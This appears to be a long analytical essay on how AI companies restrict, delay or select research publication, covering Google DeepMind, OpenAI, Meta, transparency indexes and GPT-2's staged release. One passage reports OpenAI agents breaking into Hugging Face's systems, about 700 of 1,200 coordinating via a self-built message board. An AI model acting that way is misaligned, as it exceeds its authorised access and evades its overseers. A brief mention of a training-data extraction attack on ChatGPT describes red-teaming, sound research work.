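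*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) says that Google fired Gebru after she refused to retract published work. That isn't quite right, because the paper she refused to retract did not come out until March 2021, after she had left Google. The account also leaves out Google's version of events.

Later in December 2020, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Google had introduced another kind of review that year for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they started work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters also found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a study on recommendation systems to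 "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The researchers later removed all references to Google's products.

The recommendation study is clearer evidence about embarrassment than the Gebru case, because the manager put the request in writing and the authors' changes matched it. The study still came out, so anyone who counted Google's papers that year would have counted it as a success for open publication.

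### Google DeepMind's rules in 2025

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, in 2023. Carlini had joined Brain because he thought it was the best place for open research, and he wrote that getting papers approved became considerably harder over the following years. He wanted the science of security flaws to be open by default. He also wanted papers to be written by scientists for other scientists, without promotional language or legalistic hedging, which suggests he objected to reviewers' changes to the wording as well as to delays. He blamed the lab's leaders and praised his direct managers. He chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so outsiders cannot check them against particular papers.

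A month later the Financial Times described DeepMind's rules, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. News summaries of the report disagree about the six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says papers wait up to six months, while ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* (2025) says they wait at least six months. An author knows when a paper can come out only if six months is the maximum, because with a minimum the reviewers could still refuse it after the wait.

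The embargo's reach also depends on how managers decide which papers are strategic. It affects a small part of the lab's work if they count only methods that Gemini uses, but most research on language models if they count anything a competitor might read with interest. ZDNet Korea reports that insiders said publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers and contributed to the major conferences. Both statements could be true, because DeepMind's figure covers the whole lab, which also works on biology, weather and robotics.

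DeepMind acknowledged a change of policy, according to ITdaily. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the company defended its stricter rules as a balance between advancing research and protecting its competitive interests. A lab can also prevent a paper by giving the project no computing power. ITdaily reports that teams working on Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams did.

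The Financial Times's sources described two papers that DeepMind had held back. One compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 and found Gemini less capable and less safe, according to elbalad.news' *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*. If the sources described that paper correctly, DeepMind most likely held it back to avoid embarrassment. Competition and danger are weaker explanations, because OpenAI could have tested both models itself, and a comparison of scores gives attackers little help unless it includes the prompts that got past the safeguards.

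The other paper revealed security weaknesses in ChatGPT. The sources said that DeepMind worried about looking hostile to OpenAI or seeming to retaliate against it. The reply, which ZDNet Korea attributes to DeepMind and elbalad.news to a source close to it, was that the lab does not suppress security research but follows a responsible disclosure policy, under which it lets the affected company fix the fault and then publishes. This describes the lab's general practice and doesn't explain what happened to this paper.

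DeepMind did let its staff publish an embarrassing flaw in a rival's product well after the merger with Brain. In November 2023, Carlini, several DeepMind colleagues and academic co-authors published an attack that made ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. They had told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. Carlini says he had to force his papers through, so a less determined author might not have succeeded.

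### Changes at Google since 2025

In August 2026 DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive and became chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Google announced no change to the publication rules, but the people who apply them now answer more directly to the parent company.

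Later that month the press reported that Google would also move DeepMind's "AI responsibility" team, about 90 people, into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reported that the team assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The team also studies how people interact with chatbots and how this affects them psychologically.

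Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the findings of the Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal email and staff discussions about the move. Team members feared that they would lose independence, see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, and so no longer know which questions to study. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company said that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products.

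In April 2024 Google had given almost the opposite reason for moving responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind. It wanted them closer to where it builds its models, according to its *Building for our AI future*. In 2022 it had moved another team to global affairs. That team reviewed products for ethical problems and had stopped the release of some image and voice generators. Google described the move as more centralised governance, but some team members worried about how it would affect their work, according to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

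The 2026 move changes who is hurt by unfavorable findings. A head of research may get some credit for a careful paper on how chatbots harm lonely users, but a head of lobbying has to answer the regulators who read it. None of this shows that Google has blocked a study of Gemini's risks.

### Three disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's earliest known dispute over a paper did not involve publication review. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on the board that controlled OpenAI. In October 2023, she and two colleagues published a paper on how companies and governments can make their intentions about AI believable. They praised Anthropic for delaying the release of Claude, and contrasted this with the rush and corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch appeared to have caused.

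Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected strongly to the paper (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). The New York Times obtained an email in which Altman told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner. He argued that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and American regulators were investigating the company at the time. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. The next month the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and Toner left the board. The paper was one of several causes of that conflict.

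Altman had a point about her position, since readers could take a director's criticism as a sign that the board distrusted management. But OpenAI's board was meant to supervise him on behalf of a non-profit mission, and he was complaining to someone whose job included judging his conduct. His complaint was about the harm to OpenAI, and the paper contained no trade secrets or dangerous methods.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years there. His teams had started its programme of outside testing and written much of its first system cards. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company was so prominent, and reviewed its outputs from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but he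 wrote that the limits had "become too much" for him.

Meyer wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage's own account was milder. He described the combined burden of many reviewers and did not accuse anyone of suppressing a finding. His other reasons for leaving were that he wanted to be, and to seem, less biased about his employer, and that he thought he had done most of what he could inside the company. He said it was hard to tell which reason was most important.

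OpenAI answered Brundage warmly and said that independent work would give him more influence. It also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he had not yet decided whether to accept them because they might compromise his independence. Altman, the chief executive, was among the people who commented on drafts of his farewell post, and Brundage may have softened it as a result. He is still an unusually good witness because he used his own name and had written the rules himself.

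The dispute over OpenAI's economic research is more serious because it concerns whether the company held back unwelcome findings. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team, left in September 2025. WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on the harm AI could do to the economy, which had contributed to at least two departures from the team. Cunningham reportedly wrote in a parting message to colleagues of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces this part of WIRED's story.

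Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but was more than a research institution. He wrote that, as the leading company putting AI into the world, it was expected to take responsibility for the outcomes, so it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. OpenAI said publicly that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope.

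The evidence for these claims varies in strength. WIRED obtained a copy of Kwon's memo, so his words are documented. *Tom Cunningham*, a staff page at METR, the research organisation he joined, confirms his old and new jobs but gives no reason for the change. Anonymous sources described his parting message, and he declined to comment. Four anonymous people support the broader claim that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish bad news. They may well be right, but the published extracts don't identify any paper that OpenAI stopped, whereas the sources at DeepMind described two.

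Kwon's memo is consistent with both sides' accounts. A company can reasonably want to offer remedies along with a warning about lost jobs. But if reviewers made remedies a condition of publication, they would delay mainly the unfavourable papers, because a paper on how much time workers save needs no remedy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that OpenAI later shared a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, but one favourable result proves little. In 2023, OpenAI researchers and an outside colleague had also estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, which many readers found alarming.

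According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Google has a similar arrangement for its responsibility team. An OpenAI job advertisement on the website of Thrive Capital, an OpenAI investor, calls the economics team the company's central hub for "understanding and communicating" AI's economic effects. Many research groups do both, but the people who handle communication have a reason to prefer some findings to others.

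In 2026 OpenAI began to support outside economists through a programme it describes in *Economic Research Exchange*. It said it would judge proposals on rigour, feasibility, clear milestones and fit with the programme's priorities. OpenAI chooses these projects before anyone knows the results, so it can't select for favourable results at that stage, though it can favour some questions over others. The programme will add more to the public evidence if the economists are free to publish their findings without OpenAI's approval.

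### What other companies say about their policies

OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company publishes most of its AI research but expects safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It also promises to share more research on safety, policy and standards. The charter does not mention commercial reasons for secrecy, which OpenAI first cited prominently in its 2023 GPT-4 report.

In 2023, Anthropic explained its line between safety and capabilities research by saying that it did not want to speed up AI progress. Carlini, who moved there from DeepMind, says he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at every level of the company. He says they consistently told him that safety should not be a competitive advantage, and that they did not publish work on training the best model because they did not consider it research. He admits that he received special treatment and doesn't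 know whether others would get the same assurances.

Anthropic's line between safety and capabilities research is sometimes hard to apply. A study of how a model represents facts, for example, may help researchers detect when it is lying, but may also help engineers make it more accurate. Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy is that it does not want to speed up AI, but a purely commercial company would make the same decision. That reason and commercial interest would lead to different decisions if Anthropic had a capabilities finding that it could profitably publish, or a safety finding that embarrassed it.

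Meta's research lab FAIR long described its aim as advancing AI through open research for everyone's benefit. In 2025 Meta introduced an extra review there, which became public because staff talked about it. That July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, but he was referring to models, not papers. Microsoft's research division, founded in 1991, ranked advancing the state of the art in its fields above moving results into products.

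These statements differ in how much they commit each company to. Anthropic's is specific enough for a researcher to predict roughly which papers will be approved. OpenAI's indicates the direction in which its policy is moving, while Meta's and Microsoft's set out an aim. None of the statements specifies who reviews a paper, how long the review may take or where an author can appeal. Where the statements give a reason for secrecy, it is danger or the pace of progress. No company says it will hold back research because the results look bad, although the complaints at Google and OpenAI were mostly about this.

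### What selective publication does to the evidence

Suppose a company runs ten studies of how its chatbot affects students' exam marks. The changes, in points, are +4, +3, +3, +2, +1, +1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, which average zero. If the company publishes only the six favourable studies, readers see an average gain of 2.3 points, even though nobody has faked anything and each of the six studies may be excellent.

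How strongly the published studies support a claim depends on how many others were left unpublished. If the chatbot had no effect, each study would be as likely to come out favourable as unfavourable. The chance of six favourable results from six studies would then be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, so those results would be strong evidence that the chatbot helps. But if the company ran ten studies, the chance of at least six favourable results would be about 38%, and the same six papers would be hardly any evidence. A reader who doesn't know how many studies the company ran can't tell these situations apart.

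In his 2020 defence of Google's review, Dean wrote that more than 1,000 projects a year became published papers and that many others did not. Most of the others probably went unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a dull result or a researcher who moved on. But he did not say how many papers reviewers had stopped, or how many of those contained bad news.

Readers of AI research usually don't know that an unpublished study exists, so they can't tell a company that hides a bad result from one that never looked for it. This makes it hard for them to protect themselves by treating silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a seller who can't lie may end up revealing nearly everything, because buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out, but their argument requires buyers to know that the seller has the information.

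Delay also distorts the record. If reviewers approve good news in one month and bad news in seven, the public will always have too favourable a view of the newest models, because the bad news arrives six months later. By the time a critical study appears, the company may have replaced the model and can truthfully say the study is out of date.

Companies can also influence results before there is anything to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards used in studies involving Meta's researchers. One study of benefits to well-being counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10% of the time (p < 0.1). In a study of the 2020 American election, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The raw p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.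 They treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the standard used in the well-being study.

The correction was good practice, since anyone who tests enough outcomes will find an apparent effect by chance. Different teams wrote the two studies, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone at Meta chose the standards to suit the answers, but it shows why readers need to know what standard a study used as well as what it concluded.

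A company can go further and not collect the data. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been made to protect minors' privacy. Privacy law does restrict data about children, so that reason may be genuine, but the deletions would still leave the public with less evidence.

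### The comparison with tobacco, asbestos and oil

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies are repeating what older industries did. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease, because it appeared in their own workers. Exxon's scientists made accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s. Tobacco companies published research that made smoking look much safer than independent studies did. In each case the company learned about the harm early, had no profitable way to remove it, and kept quiet or obscured the evidence for decades.

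They think technology companies are in some ways harder to check. An oil company had to decide to study the climate, while a social media platform is likely to discover harm from the user data it collects in the ordinary course of business. The staff who see the data have signed confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. Outsiders can't get the data unless the company shares it, so they can't test for harm as independent doctors did when they compared smokers with non-smokers.

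This part of the comparison fits AI companies well for some questions and badly for others. Only OpenAI can see how hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT over several years, so an outside psychologist who wants to know whether it makes them lonelier has to recruit volunteers. But anyone with an account can test whether the model gives biased or dangerous answers. A cigarette company could hide what it knew about its additives more easily than an AI company can hide how a public chatbot behaves.

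There is also less direct evidence about AI companies. Most of the examples of hidden research in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* concern Meta's social media and headsets. For AI, the paper relies mainly on the Gebru case and on companies' habit of promoting benefits such as better medical diagnosis. Historians of tobacco can read millions of internal documents released through American lawsuits, while the evidence about AI labs consists of a few leaked memos and a number of anonymous witnesses. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say the leaks probably indicate much more suppressed research. They may be right, but people tend to leak the worst things they have seen, so leaks are a poor guide to how common suppression is.

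AI companies also publish bad news that a tobacco company would have kept secret. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, OpenAI released a technical report in August 2026 on how its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and called the incident a "warning shot". The break-in was already widely known, so OpenAI had less reason to stay silent. Still, it reported details that outsiders could not have found, including that about 1,200 agents had built themselves a message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Some AI companies also benefit from talking about danger, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. They gain less from publishing on duller harms, such as lost jobs or a product that is worse than a competitor's.

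Competition also gives AI companies a reason to publish flaws in each other's models, since a company gains customers when its rival's model looks unsafe. Tobacco companies, by contrast, shared an interest in denying that smoking kills. But if DeepMind's researchers are right about the ChatGPT paper, DeepMind passed up a chance to expose a rival's flaws because it did not want to seem hostile. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models, but they had agreed to do so in advance. Companies that expect retaliation may prefer to let academics report their rivals' faults.

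Medicine has partly remedied selective publication by registering clinical trials before they start, so everyone can see later if a result is missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals should require companies to get approval from an independent ethics board for research on people, perhaps together with registration, which would give an idea of how much of this research is never published. An AI company might object that a list of its current studies would show rivals what it is working on, though it could largely avoid this problem by publishing the list a year late. A harder problem is that a company can analyse its own data privately at almost no expense, then register only the studies whose results it already expects to like.

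## How much AI companies still disclose

Outsiders can't observe companies' publication reviews, so researchers measure disclosure by what companies release. They have counted papers, sorted them by subject, and checked which facts each company gives about its main model. Some of the results conflict, partly because each method leaves out something that companies publish a lot of.

### Counting papers

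A July 2026 preprint co-written by John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, examined 317 AI companies valued above $1 billion. It found that more than half had never led a paper and that OpenAI accounted for about 40% of the citations.

A company without papers isn't necessarily hiding anything. Many AI start-ups sell an application that runs on another company's model, and they may have done no research worth publishing. The count also excludes Google, and it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, so a lab could describe its model at length in a technical report that the count would miss.

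OpenAI probably looks so dominant in the preprint largely because the preprint leaves out Google. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It splits the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this method, Google DeepMind has 58% of the five companies' citations and OpenAI has 15%. Without Google, OpenAI's share would be 35%, close to the figure in the preprint, though the two samples cover different companies.

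Citation totals can also depend on a single paper. The data that Strauss and colleagues used lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they counted had 17,709 in total. Adding the missing paper would raise OpenAI's share of citations from 15% to 23%. They also found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a public research database, and had to collect them from the company's website.

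Trends over time are more useful for judging whether companies have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that fewer papers came out in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. That fall could reflect the lab's tighter publication rules or its shift toward building Gemini. The decline was broad, perhaps because the database was still missing some 2024 papers when the study's data ended in March 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a later version of the same database, shows 6.3% more AI publications of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023.

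The best long-run data come from conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their most important work. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to read the 56,800 papers that five leading conferences published from 2014 to 2024, and checked 160 by hand (*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, 2026). The share of experimental papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

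The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies could have published more papers every year and still lost share to universities. Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has fallen, but their chart shows only industry's percentage of the total. Their measure also counts a university paper with one co-author at a bank the same as a paper written entirely inside a frontier lab.

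Over the same decade, papers became much easier to check. Coakley and colleagues looked for seven things in each paper: the code, a public dataset, the split between training and test data, a step-by-step outline of the algorithm, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. The share of papers with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%. University papers were usually better documented until 2017, but company papers have been since 2018. Over the whole period, company papers were ahead in 200 of 378 comparisons and university papers in 177, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

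The improvement since 2018 doesn't prove that companies have become more open. Coakley and colleagues point out that a company that publishes only what it doesn't mind rivals copying has little reason to hold back the code. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers a year, half of them with code. If it then blocks the 50 without code because they are too valuable, its rate of code sharing rises from 50% to 100%, although it releases no more code than before and publishes half as many papers.

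Coakley and colleagues also estimated that another team could reproduce 28% of papers from 2014 and 64% from 2024. They assumed, without rerunning any experiments, that 86% of papers with code and public data could be reproduced, and 33% of papers with public data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only the data, so the estimate is 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%, or about 64%. But the two rates come from a small earlier study, in which 6 of 7 and 5 of 15 attempts succeeded, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Coakley and colleagues also counted a paper as sharing its code if it contained a link, even if the link no longer worked.

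Companies are also writing fewer of the most influential papers on their own. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, Stanford HAI credited industry with 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024. It counts papers that companies write with universities separately. Google alone had authors on seven of the top papers of 2024, so companies may partly have switched to writing with academics. The 2024 ranking may also change as researchers go on citing those papers.

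### What the papers are about

A lab can publish hundreds of papers and still avoid the subjects that could hurt it. Strauss and colleagues compared the subjects covered by the five companies with those covered by six leading American universities. They found 9,439 papers on generative AI and used a language model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. These made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

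Most of the companies' safety research was about training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. The companies published much less on what happens once people use a model, and left research on bias largely to universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use every day to block harmful requests and answers.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight risky uses and effects of AI. They found matches in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The counts below split the credit for each joint paper among its authors.

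| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| *All generative AI papers* | *3,578* | *1,527* |

The universities published 2.3 papers for each company paper overall, but the ratio was more than six to one on misinformation and almost six to one on medicine. On accuracy, which includes the false statements that models make up, companies published nearly as many papers as the universities. Invented facts embarrass a company, but customers notice them anyway, and reducing them gives the company a better product to sell. A company would gain much less by showing that its chatbot was addictive.

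The search probably missed some relevant work. Its medical terms include "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it might not match a paper on how well a model diagnoses patients. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, where companies sometimes discuss persuasion. They found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. But OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT in March 2025, the last month they covered, so the search either missed it or ended before it was published.

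Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect on commercial motives and the field's interest in extreme risks. Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, because the share of papers on these subjects was only two percentage points higher at universities, which don't sell chatbots. Academics may lack data on how customers use the products, and Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers and auditors access to some of that data.

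### What companies disclose about their models

Research papers often have nothing to do with the models a company sells, so *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asks 100 yes-or-no questions about the main model of each of 13 companies. Thirty-four questions cover how the company built the model, including its data, workers and compute. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company handles misuse. A company earns one point for each satisfactory disclosure.

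Two researchers independently scored every question and agreed on 89.4% of the answers. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. The final average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

| Company | Score | Change since 2024 | Open weights | Basic facts about the model (of 4) | Risks (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes | 4 | 5 |
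| Writer | 72 | +16 | No | 3 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | No | 1 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | No | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | No | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | No | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | No | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | New | No | 0 | 0 |

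Much of the 17-point fall in the average score since 2024 came from a change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers averaged less than 22 points, and several high scorers from 2024 had dropped out. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by about six points, from 55 to 49.

The researchers also changed the questions. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the rest became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

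The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the web page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The drop matters because companies had used their 2024 reports to release facts they had never published before. In 2025 the researchers themselves had to search for public information on six companies, including Anthropic. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part and have no score.

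Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs gave the compute, energy use and carbon emissions for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 one. About half the companies described the stages of their model's training, fewer than in earlier editions. IBM earned the highest score in the project's history despite the stricter questions.

IBM's score shows that a company can answer almost every question, but IBM had less to lose from disclosure than a frontier lab. It told the researchers that a Granite model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million, including data and failed experiments. The largest models cost far more, and their developers disclose the least about compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models.

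A company's total score is a rough guide to what a reader can learn about a model's dangers, because every question counts equally. A company earns as much for stating how much water it used in training as for testing risks before release and publishing the results. It can also earn some points without giving the information if it explains that another firm has it or that a contract forbids disclosure.

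The researchers also missed some information. For the six companies without their own reports, they ran an AI agent alongside the human search. On average, the agent found extra information for 13 questions per company and the humans for 8. The combined search found more than either alone but was probably still incomplete. Information that a specialist team overlooks is also not much use to an ordinary customer.

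Open weights don't guarantee a high score. The five companies that had released their main model's weights averaged 50 points (39 without IBM), against 35 for the other eight. Releasing the weights earns one point directly and makes a few others easy to get, since anyone who downloads a model can work out its size and architecture. But nobody can learn from the weights who uses the model or whether the developer tested it for risks.

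DeepSeek earned three of the four points for basic facts about its model but one of the five for risks. OpenAI earned none for basic facts and three for risks. An engineer who wants to build on a model may therefore consider DeepSeek more open, while a regulator worried about misuse may consider OpenAI more open.

The scores cover models that the companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. These scores are the latest available, but the companies have since replaced the models. Meta, for instance, earned its 31 points with Llama 4, before it moved to the closed Muse Spark.

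Stanford HAI checked fewer facts about more models. It used a list of 95 notable models from 2025 that the research group Epoch AI selected by hand. Developers released 80 of them without the training code and made that code open source for only 4. Industry made over 90% of these models but produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024.

Missing figures can also create false trends. In Stanford HAI's data, the largest reported models have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, so nobody can tell from this data whether models stopped growing. Epoch AI can still estimate training compute from a developer's hardware, or from test scores if it has nothing better, and those estimates have kept rising.

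Companies disclose more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. In the transparency index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only 4 tested its risks before release and published the results at launch. Stanford HAI similarly found that almost all leading developers reported results on standard benchmarks of ability, such as SWE-bench for programming, but few reported results on safety and fairness benchmarks. According to AI News, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety and fairness benchmarks that Stanford HAI tracked.

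Other developers may have described their own safety tests in system cards, but outsiders can't easily compare models evaluated with different tests, and often can't repeat the tests. Only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

### How a count can mislead

If a lab published 40 short papers one year and only a 200-page system card the next, Strauss and colleagues would record a fall from 40 papers to zero because they exclude system cards. Coakley and colleagues would record the same fall because labs don't submit system cards to conferences.

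Suppose that 35 of the papers tested ideas on small public models, and the other 5 gave two results each about the lab's own product, which millions of people use. Someone who wants to know whether that product is safe now has 60 results from the system card instead of 10 from the papers. The card could also earn points in the transparency index for listing the risks, naming the outside testers and measuring how well the safeguards work, while the 40 papers might have earned none.

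Other scientists would probably be worse off, because they could have reused the papers' methods. Whether the lab has become more open depends on what the reader wants to do with the information.

A company can also publish more papers without disclosing much about its models. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts from October 2026 are about eleven times as many as the 64 papers Strauss and colleagues credit to the company over more than five years, but the manuscripts contain little about how OpenAI built the model that wrote them.

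### Research that nobody outside knows about

AI companies still publish research, and their conference papers now come with more code and data than they did ten years ago. But their share of conference papers is below its peak. Their disclosures about their models have also become less complete, although the decline is smaller than the headline scores suggest. The leading closed labs disclose a fair amount about risks but very little about data and compute. These measurements mostly stop in 2024 or 2025, so they don't cover more recent changes, such as OpenAI's release of its prediction figures.

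None of them shows how much finished research companies withheld. If a lab's published output falls from 100 papers a year to 60, it may have finished 100 and blocked 40. It may instead have moved researchers to product work, finished only 60 and released them all. Or it may have hired hundreds of people, finished 300 and blocked 240.

The transparency index partly avoids this problem by using a fixed list of questions. Every developer knows roughly how much compute it used, so if it gives no figure, outsiders know it is withholding one. This doesn't work for every question. For example, no company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, but some may never have checked.

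Nobody can draw up a similar list of discoveries, because outsiders don't know what a company's researchers have found. Google DeepMind reportedly held back a comparison of Gemini with GPT-4, and outsiders heard about it only because current and former staff talked to the Financial Times.

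## Safety arguments for secrecy and for openness

AI companies often justify withholding research by saying that publishing it would be dangerous. Such a danger is called an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as an accurate account of how to disable a model's safeguards. A company may have a sound safety argument and still keep the research secret mainly for money, so its argument and its motive need to be assessed separately.

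### The case for secrecy

The safety argument for secrecy rests on the fact that some findings help attackers more than defenders. In 2024 Microsoft described VALL-E 2, a system that could copy a person's voice from three seconds of audio, and said it had no plans to release the system. A fraudster could use such a tool the day they got it, while defending against it means persuading millions of people to stop trusting voices they recognise.

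Most AI research does not directly help attackers. A better training method is harmless in itself, but publishing it lets every lab build stronger models sooner. That leaves less time for safety work and for governments to prepare. Publication also narrows the leading lab's advantage, which gives that lab more reason to hurry.

Publication is also irreversible. A company can't take back a paper that people have read or weights that they have downloaded, but it can later release what it withholds today, so it has a reason to wait when it doesn't know how dangerous a finding is. This argument supports delay better than permanent secrecy, and delay also does irreversible harm. If a company withholds a safety method for a year, other labs will have trained that year's models without it.

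The safety arguments for secrecy hold only if secrecy keeps findings from spreading. If attackers or rivals would soon have a finding anyway, a company that withholds it loses the benefits of publication and prevents little harm.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a language model on safety grounds in February 2019. It had trained the model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would publish a paper and a much smaller version but hold back the full model, the dataset and the training code. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers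 could reproduce the model.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected partners received the larger versions early. Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the purpose was to leave time between releases for studying risks and benefits.

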